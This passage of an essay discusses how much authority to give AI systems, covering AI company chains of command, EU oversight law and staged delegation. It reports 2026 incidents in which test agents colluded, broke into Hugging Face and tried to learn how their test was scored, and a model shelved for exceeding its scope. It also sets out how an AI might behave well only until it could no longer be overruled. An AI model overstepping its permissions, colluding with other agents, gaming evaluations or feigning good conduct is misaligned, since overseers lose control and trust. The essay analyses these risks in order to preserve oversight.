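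But people have other protections besides being needed. Pensioners in rich democracies mostly don't work, and many take more from the state than they pay in, yet politicians court them because they vote. Norway had a long-established democracy when it struck oil in 1969, and the money didn't end it. Neither case is entirely reassuring, because pensioners live among workers who are their children and who expect to grow old themselves, and Norwegians still pay taxes and staff their own police force. But the two cases suggest that laws and habits formed while people are needed can last for a while afterwards.

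*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that the gradual scenarios all assume AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose their influence. That assumption needs defending, because AI depends on chip factories, power stations and international trade, and a society in enough turmoil might fail to keep them running. A collapse would be bad, but it would differ from a smooth transfer of power. Duvenaud admits that he has no "slam-dunk story" for why people couldn't go on collecting a small income from the machine economy forever. His argument gives better reason to think people would be at the mercy of the system than to predict how it would treat them.

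### Chains of command on paper

AI companies have written down whom their systems should obey, and why. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* describes the company's assistant as "fundamentally a tool" and ranks the instructions it may receive. Root rules come first, and nobody can override them in a conversation. Next come OpenAI's adjustable system rules, followed by instructions from the "developer", which is the business that builds a product with the model (the online shop, in the case of the repair agent). The user's instructions rank below those, and default guidelines on matters such as style come last.

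Suppose the shop has told the agent never to delete orders without a manager's approval, and the engineer tells it to run a rebuild that would delete some. The agent should refuse, even if it agrees with her about the rebuild, because the shop outranks her. It can't override the rule by citing its own earlier conclusions, since OpenAI gives a model's own messages no authority. If two root rules conflict, the agent should do nothing.

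*Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains why OpenAI doesn't let its models rely on their own view of what is best. OpenAI writes that benefiting humanity is its own goal, not one it wants models to pursue autonomously. It says that if it trained them to choose which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's idea of the good, it would be judging morality on everyone's behalf. OpenAI also argues that intelligence can often replace detailed rules in mathematics, where answers are right or wrong, but that intelligence doesn't settle which trade-offs to make between values.

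OpenAI can't entirely avoid making moral judgments, because it writes the root rules. But people can read those rules and object to them, which would be harder if the model followed only its own judgment.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude also ranks the parties whose instructions count, with Anthropic first, then the businesses that use Claude, then users. The order isn't strict. For example, a business can limit what Claude does for users, but it can't turn Claude against them. When the parties disagree about safety, Anthropic gives itself the final say because current laws and norms make it responsible for training and overseeing Claude, not because it claims special wisdom. It therefore bases its authority on its position, even over a system that may become more capable than its overseers.

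Anthropic compares Claude to an employee who follows a manager's reasonable instructions without asking the reason for each one. It admits that the comparison is limited, since Claude doesn't have a human's rights, can't consent or quit as a person can, and isn't paid. Anthropic says it uses the comparison to describe how a conscientious professional behaves, and doesn't claim that a contract and a salary justify asking Claude to behave that way. It acknowledges that these differences would raise serious ethical concerns if Claude turned out to be a moral patient. The differences also matter for control, because pay and the prospect of another job help keep a human expert answerable. Without them, Claude's good conduct has to come almost entirely from its training.

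OpenAI and Anthropic largely agree that a model that thinks it knows better should say so and then do the work the user's way, as in Anthropic's example of the bug. They differ more on when it should refuse. OpenAI wants the model to obey except where a written rule requires otherwise, and to disregard instructions that look like mistakes. Anthropic also lets Claude refuse because of its own ethical judgement, even when the instruction comes from Anthropic.

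Each approach has drawbacks. A model that relies on written rules is easier to predict, but it may carry out a cruel order that nobody thought to forbid. A model with more freedom to refuse might turn that order down, but it might also refuse a proper one. That freedom is valuable if the danger is a government with perfectly obedient machines. It is also much safer than a freedom to take over, because people can still do the job some other way if an AI declines to help.

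Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic allows its model to undermine human oversight when it disagrees with people. OpenAI includes rules against undermining the chain of command among its root rules. Anthropic asks Claude not to lie, sabotage work or resist being shut down, even if Claude is confident that resisting would do good. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude might be right, but people wouldn't have Claude's evidence, and Anthropic wants them to be able to trust Claude based on the evidence they do have. It accepts that these limits will sometimes lead to a worse result.

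That reasoning holds up better under a large gap in capability than the robot's reasoning in the off-switch game, which no longer gave the robot a reason to defer once it was confident enough. But training may not make a model follow a written policy, and OpenAI states that its models don't yet fully follow the *Model Spec*. For example, it says a model can give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently in a situation that training didn't cover.

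Robotics engineers have been writing similar rules for longer. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) collects 361 requirements from 14 sources, including standards from NASA and the US aviation regulator. One of its six categories covers what the robot can do and includes rules that keep ultimate authority with people. This category is separate from the rules about who does what during a task.

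### The duty to have someone watching

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that supply a "high-risk" system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The supplier must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends. An organisation that uses the system must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

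The duty was to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed it. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) gives the new dates for high-risk systems as 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices.

Software that assigns work to the shop's staff based on their behaviour or personal traits would count as high-risk, but the agent that repairs the shop's payment service probably would not. The law focuses on what AI does to people, which makes sense for preventing unfair treatment but leaves out many of the agents that companies trust with the most access.

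Even where it applies, the duty guarantees less than it seems to. A company can give an overseer a stop button, but she will rarely press it if the system is usually right and her manager complains about delays. The requirement that she have authority as well as training gives her some protection when she does press it, but it can't enable her to judge a decision she doesn't understand.

### What happened in 2026

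In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored, not to steal the answers.

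The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face made it public on the 16th. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), the company found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI had the legal right to stop them, but for a week after the attack it didn't know they were involved.

The incident also weakens the hope that many AI systems would keep each other in check. Hundreds of these agents cooperated in something none of them had permission to do. They all came from one company, so the incident is poor evidence about how competing companies' systems would behave.

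In September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved a model called GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). OpenAI had planned to release the model to the public in October, but in the tests it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

These systems were among the most capable anyone had built, but that did not make them respect limits. This counts against Israetel's expectation that a wise enough system would notice when its aims were faulty and correct them. These systems may not yet have been wise enough, but if so, nobody knows how much more capable they would have to be, and people would have to keep them under control until they were.

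The incidents don't show that a highly capable AI could never stay within limits. The July agents were being tested on breaking into things, which makes that test a poor place to look for restraint. Both incidents involve the same company, and neither report gives how often similar agents stayed within their limits, so we can't calculate a failure rate. Developers can train agents to stay within scope and measure whether they improve, as with other skills.

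People also used their authority successfully in the second case. OpenAI tested the model, disliked the result and kept it from the public. It could do this because no customers depended on the model yet. Withdrawing a system that already ran half the country's payment services would have been much harder.

### More authority, a stage at a time

If people can't yet tell whether an AI deserves authority, they could give it a little, see what it does, and decide whether to give it more. Anthropic plans something like this for Claude. But it considers giving AI irrevocable power over important matters a much bigger step, and wants to avoid taking it now if possible.

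For the shop's repair agent, the stages might look like this.

| What the agent may do | Evidence the shop should want first | How the shop could go back |
|---|---|---|
| Recommend repairs | Correct diagnoses of faults it hasn't seen before | Ignore the advice |
| Carry out repairs that the engineer approves | Reports that match what it actually did | Refuse approval |
| Repair faults without asking, within fixed permissions | Tests in which breaking a limit would have helped it, and it didn't | Interrupt it and restore the backups |
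| Direct the staff and propose changes to its own limits | Better results from the staff, and independent audits that find no hidden mistakes | Put a manager back in charge, if one still knows the job |
| Decide what the shop is for, with nobody able to overrule it | Knowledge of what it would do once nobody could stop it | There may be no way |

Each row needs a different kind of evidence. A record of correct diagnoses justifies letting the agent advise, but it is weak evidence that the agent will stay within its permissions. The tests for the third row have to give the agent a reason to break a rule, because otherwise they can't show that it will follow the rule when it has one. GPT-6.1 Astra apparently fell short at about this stage.

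A good record also supports less than people tend to think. Suppose the agent has made 3,000 repairs without a disaster. If *p* is the chance of a disaster in each repair, and the repairs are independent, the chance of a record this clean is:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰

This falls below 5% only when *p* is more than about one in 1,000. So the record doesn't rule out a rate of one disaster per 1,000 repairs, and at that rate an agent that makes 10,000 repairs a year could cause ten disasters a year. To rule out anything worse than one in a million, the shop would need about three million clean repairs. Pooling records with other shops would help, as long as they all use the same version of the agent.

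Pooling doesn't help with the last row, because all three million repairs come from one AI with one set of aims, and all took place while people could still overrule it. If those aims would lead it to behave differently once nobody could overrule it, it would have a good reason to behave well until then. The first four stages could therefore work as intended and still give people false confidence about the fifth.

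Researchers might avoid this problem by examining the model directly to identify its goals, instead of inferring them from its behavior. If they could do that reliably, the case for refusing the last stage would be weaker. They currently can't, and the check would have to be extremely accurate because people could not correct a mistake afterwards.

Waiting also does harm. If an AI could run hospitals better than people do, patients would die while officials held more tests. This is a strong argument for moving quickly through the early stages, where most of the benefits are, because an AI can find a cure or run a ward while people keep the power to overrule it. It is a weaker argument for the last stage, where people give up that power, because the only added benefit is that they can no longer interfere.

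That benefit can be real, because people sometimes interfere for bad reasons. A government might overrule a fair AI to reward its own supporters, just as governments used to cut interest rates before elections. Britain dealt with that problem by letting the Bank of England set interest rates. But the law still lets the Treasury give the Bank orders on rates in extreme economic circumstances, and Parliament can change the law. Lawmakers could similarly make an AI's decisions hard but not impossible to overrule, for instance by requiring a public vote.

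People could also reach the last stage without choosing it, through the slow process that Kulveit and colleagues describe. They suggest tracking how many major corporate decisions are made mostly by AI and how much money it spends without supervision. A shop could use a simpler test by running its payment service without the agent for one week a year. The staff would be slower and the shop would lose some sales, but the managers would learn whether they could still dismiss the agent. If the shop couldn't get through the week, the managers would need to train some engineers before letting the agent decide anything more.
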